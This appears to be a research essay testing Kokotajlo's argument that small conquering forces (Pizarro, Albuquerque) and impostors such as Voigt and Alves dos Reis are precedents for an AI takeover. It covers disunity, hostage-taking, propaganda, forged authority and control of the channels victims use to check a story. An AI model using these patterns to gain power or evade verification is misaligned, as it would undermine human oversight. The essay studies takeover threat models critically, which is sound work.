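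The Spaniards then fired the cannon and charged. The crowd panicked and broke through part of the wall to escape. Foot soldiers killed the nobles holding up the litter, and Pizarro was cut on the hand while stopping his own men from killing Atahualpa. The attack lasted about half an hour. Xeres put the dead at 2,000, and most historians think no Spaniards died. Guns probably killed few people, since Xeres had counted only three men with firearms and about twenty crossbowmen in the company. The Spaniards killed most of the victims with horses and steel swords, attacking an unarmed crowd in an enclosed space.

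At Cajamarca, Pizarro managed to arrange a fight in which the Inca army outside the square didn't matter. If 7,000 people came into the square, there were about 42 of them for each Spaniard, and almost none could fight back. These odds were far smaller than those described by one participant in the discussion under Kokotajlo's talk, who wrote that, judging from a list of their equipment, the conquistadors should have been able to beat a force about ten times their size, but that they defeated empires ten thousand times bigger.

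### Why the army did not rescue him

The soldiers outside the town fled when they saw the survivors running, and there is no sign that they tried to attack later. Other Inca armies were still intact. Miguel de Astete, who rode with Hernando Pizarro to a temple on the coast early in 1533, wrote that Atahualpa's general Chalcuchima was nearby with 55,000 men. Hernando had twenty horsemen and a few gunners. He sent Chalcuchima messages urging him to bring the gold for the captive Atahualpa, and in April the general entered Cajamarca with the Spaniards.

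According to Xeres, Atahualpa assured Pizarro that nobody in the country would move without his permission. In captivity, Atahualpa continued to receive chiefs and send out orders, which people obeyed. He also had a strong reason to keep his armies away, because the Spaniards would probably have killed him if the armies attacked. Pizarro could therefore keep armies inactive hundreds of miles away by holding Atahualpa captive.

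Centralization alone doesn't explain this. Once Moctezuma was no longer useful to the Aztecs, they chose another emperor and drove the Spaniards out. The most obvious replacement for Atahualpa was Huáscar, but Atahualpa's generals already held him prisoner. They killed him soon after Cajamarca, probably on Atahualpa's orders, though Atahualpa denied it. Many lords who might have organized a response had died in the square, and Huáscar's supporters didn't want to rescue the man who had defeated them.

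Atahualpa offered as ransom to fill a room 22 feet long and 17 feet wide with gold to a line well above a man's head, then fill it twice with silver, all within two months. The treasure took longer to arrive, and the delay helped Pizarro because Almagro reached him with reinforcements while the Inca armies waited.

The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in July 1533. In a letter of November 1533, reproduced in *Return from Lands of Incas* (2012), Hernando Pizarro wrote that they did so because of a report that Atahualpa had assembled troops to attack them. Hernando had already left for Spain and was repeating what his brother Francisco had told him, so the letter is poor evidence that the plot existed. It adds that Francisco replaced Atahualpa as ruler with a hostile brother.

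Pizarro lost his hold over Atahualpa's generals when he executed Atahualpa, and one of them, Quisquis, fought the Spaniards on their way to Cusco. But the execution also let Pizarro present himself to Huáscar's side as their avenger. His first puppet emperor died within months. The second, Manco Inca, was a young half-brother of Huáscar who had escaped Quisquis's killings in Cusco and needed protection. Pizarro took Cusco with Manco's help in November 1533.

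### The peoples who joined the Spaniards

Most of Pizarro's allies joined him after Cajamarca, for their own reasons. The Cañari of southern Ecuador had suffered most from Atahualpa, who destroyed their city of Tumebamba and massacred its people for resisting him. The Huanca of the central highlands wanted revenge on the Incas for conquering them a few generations earlier. The Chachapoya of the northern forests wanted independence. Huanca and Cañari soldiers reinforced Pizarro for the advance on Cusco.

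They joined after the capture, when the Inca state was already in disarray, so they risked less than the Tlaxcalans, who had joined Cortés while the Aztec Empire was intact.

More Spaniards also kept coming. Pedro de Alvarado, who had carried out the massacre in Tenochtitlan, brought 500 Spaniards and thousands of Guatemalans towards Quito without royal permission, and was ready to attempt the conquest himself if Pizarro failed. *The Conquest of the Americas* says Almagro paid him to go home and leave most of his troops behind. Pizarro thus gained men from a rival, as Cortés had from Narváez.

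### Manco Inca's rising and the war after it

The Spaniards in Cusco mistreated Manco, and Gonzalo Pizarro, another of Francisco's brothers, took Manco's wife. In the spring of 1536 Manco escaped and raised tens of thousands of soldiers. From May they besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cusco, and another Inca army attacked Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast. So the Incas could still organize a war across much of the country once they had an emperor who was free to give orders.

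The besieged Spaniards survived with the help of indigenous auxiliaries, who fought, carried loads and found food. In January 1537 Hernando Pizarro tried to end the siege by attacking Manco's headquarters at Ollantaytambo. By one estimate, he led 100 Spaniards and 30,000 auxiliaries. Even if the number of auxiliaries is several times too high, the Spaniards were a small minority of the force. Manco won that battle, but he gave up the siege in March as Almagro's army returned from Chile.

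Almagro then seized Cusco from the Pizarros. Hernando had him executed in 1538, and Almagro's supporters killed Francisco Pizarro in 1541. Gonzalo rebelled against the king's viceroy, and royal forces defeated and executed him in 1548. Sixteen years after Cajamarca, the Pizarros had lost Peru to the Crown, which had licensed their conquest.

Manco meanwhile withdrew to Vilcabamba, a forested region northwest of Cusco, and set up an independent Inca state there. He sheltered some of Almagro's men, who murdered him in 1544, but his sons ruled after him. The Spaniards did not take Vilcabamba until 1572, when the viceroy Francisco de Toledo invaded it and executed the last emperor, Túpac Amaru.

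Cajamarca is the case in which a tiny force did the most by itself, but it gave Pizarro only a hostage. Gaining control of Peru took thousands of other people and four decades, most of them after Pizarro's death.

### Writing, experience and surprise

Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) lists Spanish steel, horses, ships and diseases among the causes of the conquest. It also emphasizes writing as a reason Atahualpa walked into the trap. Literate Spaniards had inherited knowledge of many other societies, and reports of Cortés's success had circulated in print. The Incas kept records on knotted cords but had no writing, and Atahualpa had apparently heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

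A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk said that the Incas would never have thought that someone might invite an emperor to a meeting and then kidnap him, and that a superintelligent AI's moves might be equally hard for people to foresee.

Another commenter objected that Pizarro himself was illiterate, and that the Aztecs had writing and still lost their leader to a kidnapping. The commenter added that Pizarro, who was in the Americas when Cortés won, could have heard about the victory by word of mouth, and that the Incas were familiar with deception. The civil war supports this last point, because Huáscar's men are said to have seized Atahualpa during a festival before he escaped. Atahualpa may also have been planning to trap the Spaniards.

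The second commenter preferred an explanation credited to Kokotajlo, that the Spaniards had dealt with more cultures than the Incas and had far more practice at first contacts. This fits the evidence better than the explanation based on writing. Pizarro could copy the capture of Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had no comparable story to learn from. An AI trained on written history would have plenty of this second-hand experience without needing Pizarro's years in the Americas.

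Overconfidence probably mattered at least as much. According to Xeres, Atahualpa said after his capture that his captains had told him to think lightly of the Spaniards. A ruler who expects treachery may still attend a meeting if he thinks the other side is too weak to gain from it.

### How Peru differed from Mexico

Pizarro started with money, experienced soldiers, horses and a royal licence, so he was weak only compared with the empire he attacked. He relied on the authority of the Spanish Crown, then of his captive Atahualpa, whose orders kept the Inca armies away, and finally of Manco, his puppet ruler. Relying on Atahualpa worked for eight months, and relying on Manco worked for less than three years.

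Atahualpa and his commanders were best placed to stop Pizarro. They could have held the mountain pass or attacked the Spaniards in the town on their first night. One Inca envoy is said to have advised trapping the Spaniards in their sleeping quarters and burning them. Atahualpa had enough men to do any of this but didn't think it was necessary.

In Mexico, Tlaxcala still had its army and could set terms for helping Cortés. In Peru, the civil war had already been fought, so the losers had no army left to bargain with, and the winners depended on one man, Atahualpa. Historians are unsure whether a united Inca Empire would have beaten the Spaniards in the long run, but Pizarro would have faced a different empire if he had arrived with his army five years earlier. He exploited the civil war well, but he did not cause it and learned of it only after he had landed.

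## Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, and the dispute over disease

Epidemics struck Mexico and Peru before Spain gained control, so neither case shows what a small force could have done against a healthy society. The Portuguese campaigns in the Indian Ocean are a better test. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, a nobleman in his fifties when he began, seized three of the richest ports in Asia. The people he fought had already been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans, and many had guns and steel. Kokotajlo used Albuquerque as his third precedent, and relied on him heavily when critics attributed the conquest of the Americas to disease.

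### Heavy guns at sea

Vasco da Gama reached India by sea in 1498. Portugal, a kingdom of about a million people, wanted to bring Asian spices to Europe on its own ships and shut out the Muslim merchants who shipped them through the Red Sea. It could not send large armies that far, but its ships could carry heavy cannon.

*Arms and the Asian* (Subrahmanyam and Parker, 2008) describes how these ships fought. In 1500 the king told a commander bound for India to keep his distance from hostile ships and use only artillery. Two years later a squadron of 18 ships met about 90 off the south-west coast of India. The Portuguese sailed past in a line, firing their big guns at the waterline and smaller ones at the rigging and crowded decks, then turned round and did it again. The Indian ships carried many guns too, but these were too small to damage a hull.

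Other navies soon learned to fight back. In 1508, at Chaul, a fleet from Egypt and the Indian port of Diu defeated a Portuguese squadron and killed its commander. The Portuguese destroyed the Egyptian fleet the next year, but Subrahmanyam and Parker think the Egyptians lost mainly because their allies from Diu abandoned them. Albuquerque inherited this victory when he became governor of Portuguese India in November 1509.

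### Hormuz, Goa, Malacca and Aden

Much of the Indian Ocean's trade passed through a few narrow straits. King Manuel of Portugal wanted the ports near three of them: Hormuz at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, Aden near the entrance to the Red Sea, and Malacca on the strait between India and China.

Albuquerque first attacked Hormuz in 1507 with six ships and about 500 men. He defeated its fleet, made its young king pay tribute and started building a fort. Several of his captains then deserted to India, where the viceroy, who outranked him, took their side. Albuquerque had to leave Hormuz early in 1508.

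In early 1510 Timoji, a privateer from the Indian coast, suggested that Albuquerque attack Goa, which was not on the king's list. He told Albuquerque that the ruler of Bijapur, the Muslim sultanate that held Goa, had just died, that the heir was young, and that the city's Hindus resented Bijapur's rule. Timoji brought 2,000 men. The attackers stormed one fort, Albuquerque promised lower taxes and religious freedom, and the city accepted him without a fight.

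Albuquerque held Goa for about three months. The new sultan, Ismail Adil Shah, made a truce with his rival, the Hindu empire of Vijayanagara, and sent an army of perhaps 40,000. The Portuguese fled to their ships at the end of May, but monsoon storms trapped them in the river mouth until August. They came under fire from the shore and ate rats and leather. In November they attacked again. By then Ismail had gone to fight Vijayanagara, leaving 8,000 to 10,000 men behind, and the Portuguese took the city in a day. Albuquerque had the remaining Muslims killed, and estimated that more than 6,000 people had died in all.

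Albuquerque lost Goa when Bijapur was at peace with its neighbour and retook it when Bijapur was at war. He commanded both times, with a force of about the same size, so this is close to a controlled comparison. It suggests that the division among his enemies mattered more than his skill.

At Malacca in 1511 the sultan reportedly had 20,000 men and thousands of guns, most of them small. Albuquerque thought only 4,000 of the men were fit for battle. Estimates of his own force, including Asian auxiliaries, run from 1,000 to about 2,300, so he was outnumbered by somewhere between less than two to one and twenty to one. Malacca had no permanent walls and depended on imported rice, and its merchants did not all support the sultan. A Hindu merchant smuggled out letters from Portuguese prisoners describing the defences, and Chinese captains lent barges for the landing. The sultan lost despite having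 good intelligence himself. According to Albuquerque, he had estimated the number of soldiers in the fleet to within three men.

Aden had strong walls, and there is no sign that Albuquerque had partners inside. In March 1513 his men climbed scaling ladders, which broke under their weight, and by midday he had withdrawn. He later admitted that he would not have attacked where he did if he had scouted first. In 1515 he returned to Hormuz, where a minister had come to dominate the king. Albuquerque's men killed the minister at a meeting, and the king became dependent on Portugal.

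| Campaign | Portuguese | Others on their side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | about 500 | few or none | tribute, then withdrawal |
| Goa, February 1510 | about 1,600 | 2,000 with Timoji, 220 from Malabar, 3,000 enslaved fighters | taken, lost in May |
| Goa, November 1510 | up to 1,680 | Timoji offered 4,000 but arrived late | taken and kept |
| Malacca, 1511 | 700 to 1,500 | 300 to 800 | taken and kept |
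| Aden, 1513 | 1,700 | 800 | failed |
| Hormuz, 1515 | about 1,500 | about 700 | taken and kept |

### A royal governor with a coastline

Albuquerque had far more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, with ships arriving from Portugal every year. After he lost Goa, he persuaded the commander of a Malacca-bound squadron of four ships and 300 men to join him, and more ships followed. A 2019 LSE review of a book by the historian Jorge Flores describes the Estado da Índia, Portugal's Asian empire, as a commercial enterprise with strong state backing.

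The king could also dismiss him. In 1515 Manuel replaced him with a rival, and Albuquerque died on a ship off Goa that December. Although he had seized the ports from their rulers, his command over the Portuguese came from the king.

Portugal kept Hormuz for about a century, Malacca until 1641 and Goa until 1961. It also made merchants buy passes to sail, though many evaded the system. Without Aden, it could not close the Red Sea. It gained very little land away from the coast. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) explains that the Portuguese rarely campaigned inland because most of their strength was in their ships. In 1547 a later governor, João de Castro, landed in Gujarat with about 1,800 men and chased a retreating army of about 5,000. He stopped when he realized that it was drawing him away from his boats on the river. The Gujaratis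 would not fight near the river, so there was no battle.

### Kokotajlo's essay

Kokotajlo already knew about Cortés and Pizarro when he wrote his 2020 essay for AI Impacts. He guessed that similar conquests had happened elsewhere around the time of theirs, searched, and found Albuquerque the same morning. Albuquerque is somewhat better evidence than a favourite example would be, because Kokotajlo made his prediction before he looked, though a search for successful conquerors leaves out the failures.

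He argued that three such men from one corner of Europe, within a few decades, were too many to put down to luck or individual genius, so something the Spaniards and Portuguese shared had to explain their success. He proposed better technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning", though neither advantage was overwhelming. He attributed the cunning to experience, since the Portuguese had spent generations taking ports and building forts around Africa. Albuquerque fits this explanation well, having fought at the capture of Asilah in Morocco in 1471, forty years before he took Malacca.

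The essay adds that such a force can succeed with a very small share of the world's resources, little prior knowledge of its targets, and infighting. Kokotajlo inferred that an AI takeover might not need swarms of tiny robots or any other new physical technology, and that better military software and better propaganda might be enough. The AI would need only the kind of lead over its opponents that the conquistadors had over theirs, not the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

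Some of the essay's claims do not fit Albuquerque. It treats all three conquests as the work of "non-state entities", completed more or less without support from home, although it also says that Albuquerque had more support than the others. It says he had carried out his plan by 1513, but he failed to take Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. It also counts the Mughals among the powers that Portugal had overtaken, but the Mughal Empire in India dates from 1526, more than ten years after Albuquerque's death.

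The point about prior knowledge is also doubtful. Albuquerque won at Goa and Malacca with detailed information from people who lived there, and he lost at Aden, where he attacked without scouting.

Albuquerque could survive disunity among his men largely because he held a royal office. In the summer of 1510 his captains mutinied when he hanged a nobleman for disobedience, and the next year a subordinate tried to sail for Malacca without permission. As governor, he could arrest them all. In 1508, by contrast, his captains could appeal to a viceroy above him, and he lost Hormuz because of a quarrel.

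### Conquest as a process of gathering allies

In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo explained more fully how the weak side wins, describing military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror does this partly by winning battles and partly by offering a better "Schelling point" than rival claimants. A Schelling point is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The conqueror can start by fighting a small rival, and each victory brings allies for the next fight.

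If a force of 500 grew by half after every victory, it would pass 100,000 after fourteen victories. But it would have to win all fourteen, and even with a 90 percent chance of winning each one, its chance of doing so would be about 23 percent. The model therefore explains both how a small force could become a large one and why most would not.

One participant in the discussion argued that if conquering one group helps with conquering the next, conquest spreads like an epidemic. Once an advantage passes some threshold, the final size of the conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a better approach than his usual one of asking how many times its own size a force could defeat.

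Another participant asked why, in that case, no empire has ever covered the world. Kokotajlo replied that distance, language and weakening loyalty make large empires harder to hold. Someone else suggested that premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which went well past this, split within a generation. Even if that figure is inexact, something slows the growth of empires, and the model does not include it.

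The model describes Mexico well, where Cortés's allies grew from a few dozen warriors to an army, but it describes the Indian Ocean badly. Albuquerque's Portuguese force roughly tripled between 1507 and 1510, but this was because he became governor. Counting local troops and enslaved fighters, he had nearly 7,000 men at Goa in February 1510. He had about 4,000 near Goa in 1512, and no more than about 2,500 on each of the expeditions to Malacca, Aden and Hormuz. Kokotajlo was right that Albuquerque had local help in many of his battles and used local people to police his ports. But although his victories brought him trade, plunder and harbours, they did not give him a growing army.

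### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI, made the most sustained criticism of the essay in a debate with Kokotajlo in the comments. Barnett argued that Old World diseases, above all smallpox, were the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas, and that European technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He cited estimates that disease eventually killed 90 percent or more of the native population. He also pointed to Africa, where Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had resistance to Old World diseases, and malaria killed Europeans there.

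If Barnett is right, the conquests say little about cunning. He thought people concerned about AI should study whether it could cause pandemics instead.

Kokotajlo first replied that Albuquerque had no help from disease. This is true, and at Goa the climate killed many of his own men. Barnett answered that Albuquerque mostly took trading ports, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was a state, with far more people and soldiers than the Portuguese brought. He is right about Malacca, but an unwalled city-state was a much smaller conquest than Mexico or Peru.

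His second reply was that the conquests would be astonishing even if disease had greatly weakened the losing side. If a small force defeats a society 10,000 times its size after disease has destroyed 90 percent of that society's strength, it has in effect beaten one 1,000 times its size. For a while his essay included the caveat that such conquests happen at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but he thought civil wars and unrest were common enough that this hardly weakened the conclusion.

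### What a 90 percent loss would do

The subtraction is correct if a society's power falls in proportion to its population. Barnett thought it would fall further, because a society that had lost nine people in ten would barely exist as a society, with nobody left to give or carry out orders. As another commenter put it, Kokotajlo assumed that losing 90 percent of the people meant losing 90 percent of the power, while Barnett assumed it meant losing something like 99.9 percent. A 99.9 percent loss would shrink odds of 10,000 to one to ten to one, which a force with horses and steel might well overcome.

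A simple calculation shows why Barnett could be right. If an order has to pass through four officials and an epidemic kills half of officials at random, the chance that all four are alive is about 6 percent. If it kills nine in ten, the chance is one in 10,000. Coordination can therefore collapse much faster than population. But a society can appoint new officials, so the calculation fits the first weeks of a disaster better than the following years.

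Inca society survived the epidemic and recovered its ability to organize, as it then raised large armies for the civil war and again for the siege of Cusco in 1536. Kokotajlo also noted that 90 percent was the toll of many epidemics over a long period, and guessed that the first wave killed closer to half. If half died and power is proportional to population, a power ratio of 10,000 to one would become 5,000 to one.

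But the starting figure of 10,000 is also misleading, because it compares soldiers with whole populations. At Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards faced an army of perhaps 30,000 to 80,000, or about 180 to 480 men each. That army assembled after the epidemic, so its size already reflects the deaths. Chroniclers also inflated such odds. Some wrote that about 100 Portuguese faced 80,000 attackers when defending the Indian port of Cochin in 1504. De Jesus gives about 130 Portuguese and a small allied army against at most 5,000 attackers.

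In Peru, the deaths of the emperor and his heir may have helped Pizarro more than hundreds of thousands of deaths among ordinary people. Neither side accounted for this in its calculations. Barnett was right that the epidemic did more than reduce the population, but succession wars can also have other causes, as Kokotajlo pointed out.

Kokotajlo suggested the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, as a test case. He predicted that few small groups of outsiders had taken over large regions in the turmoil. The best candidate for such a takeover is probably the Ottomans, then a minor power in Anatolia. They entered Europe as allies of one side in a Byzantine civil war and gained a lasting foothold there in 1354, seven years after the plague reached Constantinople. They also benefited from the dispute over the Byzantine throne. The comparison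 is imperfect, though, because the plague struck the Ottomans too, whereas smallpox largely spared the Spaniards.

Barnett's best evidence is the pattern across continents. Europeans won empires where disease helped them, ports in Asia where it favoured neither side, and mostly coastal forts in tropical Africa, where it killed them. But weapons varied along with disease. Subrahmanyam and Parker point out that the Portuguese in Asia faced firearms and steel swords, while the Spaniards in America faced wooden clubs and obsidian knives. They think Pizarro's 168 men could not possibly have destroyed the Mughal Empire. A military historian quoted by one commenter argued that any one of steel, horses, disciplined formations or germs would probably have been enough in the Americas. If so, the Spaniards did not need disease to win there, but their technological edge was not small.

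### Kokotajlo's later verdict and Sharman's challenge

After reading what he called three giant history books, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat about chaos and wrote that his original claims had been correct. When someone asked for titles, he named *The Conquest of Mexico and the Conquest of Peru* and *1493*, but could not remember which history of the Portuguese he had read. William Prescott wrote the first in the 1840s, long before historians such as Restall and Townsend revised the story using indigenous sources, and *1493* is by a journalist, Charles Mann. Kokotajlo had read more than most people in the debate, but these books were a weak basis for removing the caveat. Both American conquests happened amid epidemics, and Albuquerque took Goa permanently only while its ruler was away at war.

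The political scientist Sharman (2019) challenges the essay on different grounds in *Empires of the weak*. He argues that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries, and that they expanded by deferring to strong states in Asia and Africa, profiting from disease in the Americas, and taking control of seas that land-based rulers cared little about. Kinkel (2019) adds in a review of the book that European trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of powerful states such as the Mughal and Chinese empires.

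Later events in India partly support him. In 1632, the Mughals attacked the Portuguese settlement at Hughli in Bengal and defeated the Portuguese there. Flores, quoted in Asian Review of Books' *Empire of Contingency*, calls the Portuguese an "underdog empire" trying to survive beside the Mughals.

But local tolerance does not fully explain how Goa and Chaul held out in 1570 and 1571, when several Indian rulers attacked them and other Portuguese forts at the same time. De Jesus credits supplies and reinforcements by sea, along with diplomacy, and some Indian chronicles mention bribes. He also corrects Sharman's claim that Europeans overseas fought almost entirely differently from how they fought at home. In 1512 Albuquerque drove an army from the field near Goa with drilled formations of pikemen and gunners, which he had adopted from veterans of the wars in Italy. De Jesus mostly agrees with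 Sharman on the larger question, and thinks the Portuguese succeeded by holding strong points on the coast of a politically divided region.

Sharman's earlier article, *Myths of military revolution* (2018), names local support and allies among the main reasons for European expansion, much as Kokotajlo's talk does. But Kokotajlo expects a weak newcomer with allies to end up in charge, whereas in Sharman's account, Europeans in Asia often remained one minor power among several.

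### What survives of the essay

Kokotajlo's cases weaken the belief he set out to refute, that an AI must outmatch the whole world before it can take over. That belief rests on what he later called "the China argument": China is far more capable than any individual and still cannot conquer the world, so an AI would need to be more capable than China. None of the three conquerors was ever stronger than all his potential enemies together, and none had to be, because those enemies never combined. Albuquerque's case also shows that fewer than 2,000 Europeans could take and keep valuable cities without the help of an epidemic.

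The claim that a small edge is enough to conquer large societies has less support, because no single case shows both a small edge and a large society. In the Americas the societies were large, but the invaders had steel, horses and immunity to smallpox, and the people they fought had none of these. In Asia the Portuguese had a small edge on land and a large one at sea, and they conquered ports rather than large societies. De Jesus sees little value in comparing the two regions because conditions were so different. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the regions being similar, because he uses Albuquerque as evidence that the Spaniards could have won without disease.

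## Impostors and forgers who borrowed an institution's authority

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all started with hundreds of armed men. An AI starting without power would have none, so impostors and forgers are a closer comparison in this respect. They gained soldiers, money and in one case a throne by convincing people they were entitled to them.

### Wilhelm Voigt in Köpenick, 1906

Voigt was a 57-year-old shoemaker who had spent about half his life in prison, mostly for theft and forgery. After his release in February 1906 he found work, but the police expelled him from one town and then from Berlin because of his record. He bought the parts of a Prussian captain's uniform from second-hand dealers.

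On 16 October Voigt put the uniform on, stopped a few soldiers returning to barracks in Berlin and told them he had orders from the Kaiser. He sent their sergeant away, picked up more men from a shooting range and took about ten soldiers by train to Köpenick, a town just outside the city. They blocked the exits of the town hall while he arrested the mayor and the treasurer over supposed irregularities in the accounts. When the mayor asked for a warrant, Voigt is said to have pointed to the soldiers. He took roughly 4,000 marks, signed a receipt with a false name and had the post office block calls to Berlin for an hour. Then he sent his prisoners to Berlin under guard, told the remaining soldiers to hold the building for half an hour, and left by train.

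Voigt had no authority of his own, but the army had trained its men to obey a captain, and they obeyed him because he wore the uniform. When the mayor asked for a warrant, the soldiers served in its place. Con artists depend on obedience or trust that an institution has already built, so they can gain control quickly but lose it as soon as someone checks with the institution. When Voigt's prisoners reached a Berlin guardhouse, the officers there knew nothing about any arrests. The police caught him ten days later, after a former cellmate told them that Voigt had once described such a plan.

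### Artur Alves dos Reis and the Bank of Portugal

Reis kept his fraud going for almost ten months because he controlled the channel through which his victims tried to check his story. In 1924 he was a 28-year-old trader in Lisbon, close to bankruptcy. According to *O homem que roubou Portugal*, Bloom's history of the fraud, he had learned the value of official stamps years earlier. Before moving to the Portuguese colony of Angola in 1916, he forged a diploma from a nonexistent engineering school at Oxford University. A careless notary certified a copy, which reassured people who might have doubted a foreign diploma. Reis rose to acting chief engineer of the Angolan railway. He also had some real ability. When colleagues calculated that his new American locomotives were too heavy for the bridges, he rode one across a bridge with his wife and baby.

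In July 1924 Alves dos Reis was jailed for 54 days for embezzlement, and he used the time to study the Bank of Portugal (Wigan 2004, *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*). The bank was a private company with the government as its largest shareholder, and it had the sole right to issue banknotes in mainland Portugal. By law it could issue notes worth up to twice its capital, but it had issued more than fifty times that amount to finance the government. A former prime minister had revealed that it sometimes had notes printed in secret and left them out of its books. Its notes had not been convertible into gold since 1891, so a new note cost only the printing. No department checked for duplicate serial numbers.

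Bloom lists three problems that normally defeat counterfeiters: their plates are worse than the state's, they need petty criminals to pass the notes, and the state prosecutes them relentlessly. Reis planned to have the Bank of Portugal's own printer make his notes and to circulate them through a bank he would found. He would then buy control of the Bank of Portugal, the only body that could act against counterfeiters of its notes. He planned this in jail and carried it out after his release.

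### Which document persuaded whom

In late November 1924 Reis typed a fake contract in which the government of Angola allowed him to arrange a loan of about £1 million in return for the right to issue banknotes. Spink's *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, an article in an auction house's magazine, adds that he had it notarised and then authenticated by the British, French and German consulates. Such stamps certify only a signature or another official's stamp, but they make a document look as if several governments have approved it.

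The contract first persuaded Reis's partners, or at least gave them an excuse to take part. They were José Bandeira, whose brother António was Portugal's minister in The Hague; Karel Marang, a Dutch businessman; and Adolf Hennies, a former German spy. Reis did not tell them the whole plan. Marang took the papers to a Dutch printing firm, which declined the job but gave him a letter of introduction to Waterlow & Sons in London.

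On 4 December Marang met the chairman, Sir William Waterlow. He brought the letter, a paper from António Bandeira describing him as a representative of the Portuguese government, and a consul's visiting card. The sample banknotes he brought were the wrong ones, because another firm had printed them. Sir William explained that his firm had the plates for a different note, worth 500 escudos, with a portrait of the explorer Vasco da Gama. Marang agreed to order that note instead.

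Two weeks later Marang returned with two forged contracts and a power of attorney. In one contract, the Bank of Portugal authorised the government of Angola to have the notes printed. In the other, Angola passed this right to Reis. Sir William still wanted permission from the bank itself, so Reis forged a letter from its governor, Camacho Rodrigues, thanking the firm for its care and telling it to accept Marang's order. A London notary translated and authenticated the papers. On 6 January 1925 Sir William agreed to print 200,000 notes for £1,500. The notes had a total face value of 100 million escudos, or about £1 million.

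### Why nobody checked with the bank

Waterlow's agent in Lisbon, Henry Romer, objected. According to Papers Past's *A Colossal Fraud*, a 1939 newspaper account, he told the firm that he could not get the bank's authority because the right to print notes for the colonies belonged to another bank. Romer wrote several times, but Sir William dismissed his concerns.

Marang had prepared Sir William for such warnings by telling him that only the governor and deputy governor knew about the loan, because other directors and the rival colonial bank would oppose it. If this were true, an agent asking around in Lisbon would hear that no such plan existed, so Romer's warnings fit the story.

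Marang also insisted that every letter to the Bank of Portugal pass through him. Sir William broke this rule once and wrote directly to the governor to acknowledge his "confidential letter of 23rd December". The governor had sent no such letter and would almost certainly have asked what it was, but the bank never received Sir William's note. Either the conspirators intercepted it or it got lost in the post. When the bank sued Waterlow, Mr Justice Wright accepted that Sir William had written the note, according to Papers Past's December 1930 report *Bank-Note Fraud*. He called the printers victims of an ingenious trap but ruled that they had not taken the care that printing banknotes required.

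Reis never met Sir William. Like Nakamoto, he achieved a great deal without his victims seeing him, but he needed Marang to meet the chairman in person. The judge thought Marang's good looks and manners, as well as his credentials, had impressed Sir William.

### From suitcases of notes to a bank

Marang collected the first notes at the Ritz Hotel in London on 10 February 1925 and took them to Portugal as diplomatic luggage. Reis used freelance currency dealers to buy foreign money on the black market. His helpers also deposited the new notes at suburban bank branches and withdrew other notes from the banks' head offices.

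One suspicious bank manager sent one of Reis's notes to the Bank of Portugal, which replied that it was good. In May the bank publicly denied rumours of forgery. It had examined the paper and the printing, which were genuine because they came from its own supplier. Only the authorisation was false, which nobody could detect from a single note.

The serial numbers were harder to get right. Reis worked out the bank's system from notes in circulation, but 90,000 of his first 200,000 notes had numbers the bank had never issued. He held these back because he thought the bank would spot them, although its records were poor. In July Marang ordered 380,000 more. When Sir William noticed that their numbers duplicated those on the bank's original notes, he received another forged letter saying this was intended. Marang had already told him that the syndicate would print the word "Angola" on the notes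 after delivery.

Reis's new bank, the Banco Angola e Metrópole, received its licence in June and soon began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal. The New Zealand Herald's *Banknote Frauds* (1930) says the aim was to hide the traces of the swindle. By November Reis had 10,000 shares, little more than a fifth of the number he needed, which Wigan puts at 45,000 and Spink at half of 97,000. These figures don't support Wigan's claim that Reis came very close to buying the Bank of Portugal.

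### Four pairs of banknotes

The new bank attracted attention because it had plenty of money when other institutions were short of it. From 23 November the Lisbon newspaper *O Século* asked how it could make large loans without taking deposits. The newspaper suspected a German plot to acquire Portugal's colonies. This suspicion was wrong, but it helped to start the investigation into the bank.

In October Reis had decided to stop keeping the new notes in numerical order, so that they would look less suspicious. But a teller at a Porto firm of moneychangers thought it odd that new notes were out of sequence, and he saw his employers destroying records. He told the Bank of Portugal. On the weekend of 5 and 6 December its officials went through the stocks of notes in Porto and found four pairs with identical numbers. Each number should appear only once, so one note in each pair had to be unauthorised,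 though nobody could tell which. The police arrested Reis on board a ship as he returned from Angola.

The bank withdrew every Vasco da Gama note and exchanged legitimate and illicit ones alike because it feared a panic. It had issued 600,000 notes, but by 16 December people had handed in 715,577. The final count of illicit notes was 209,718.

Estimates of the size of the fraud differ because they measure different things. The percentages below use Wigan's figures for 1925, which put GDP at 11,368 million escudos and high-powered money (cash in circulation plus the reserves banks keep at the central bank) at 1,701 million.

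| What is counted | Notes | Million escudos | Share of GDP | Compared with high-powered money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes spent, by Wigan's estimate | 200,000 | 100 | 0.88% | 5.9% |
| Illicit notes the bank redeemed | 209,718 | 105 | 0.92% | 6.2% |
| All notes Waterlow printed for Marang | 580,000 | 290 | 2.6% | 17.0% |

*Alves Reis and the Portuguese Bank Note Scandal of 1925* (Bull, 1997) puts the illicit notes at about 16.5 percent of all banknotes in circulation. The figure probably includes every note Waterlow had printed, even those that police later seized from trunks in The Hague and a diplomat's flat in Lisbon.

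The Bank of Portugal's suit against Waterlow reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 1932. The printers argued that the bank had lost only paper and ink, since it could print replacement notes. The judges split three to two, according to Casemine's case summary, *Waterlow & Sons Ltd v. Banco de Portugal*. The minority would have awarded £8,922 for printing. The majority held that each replacement note gave away real purchasing power, and awarded £610,392 after deducting what the bank had recovered from the conspirators. Their reasoning fits the events of 1925, when Reis could spend his notes because the public trusted the bank, and the bank had to honour them to keep that trust.

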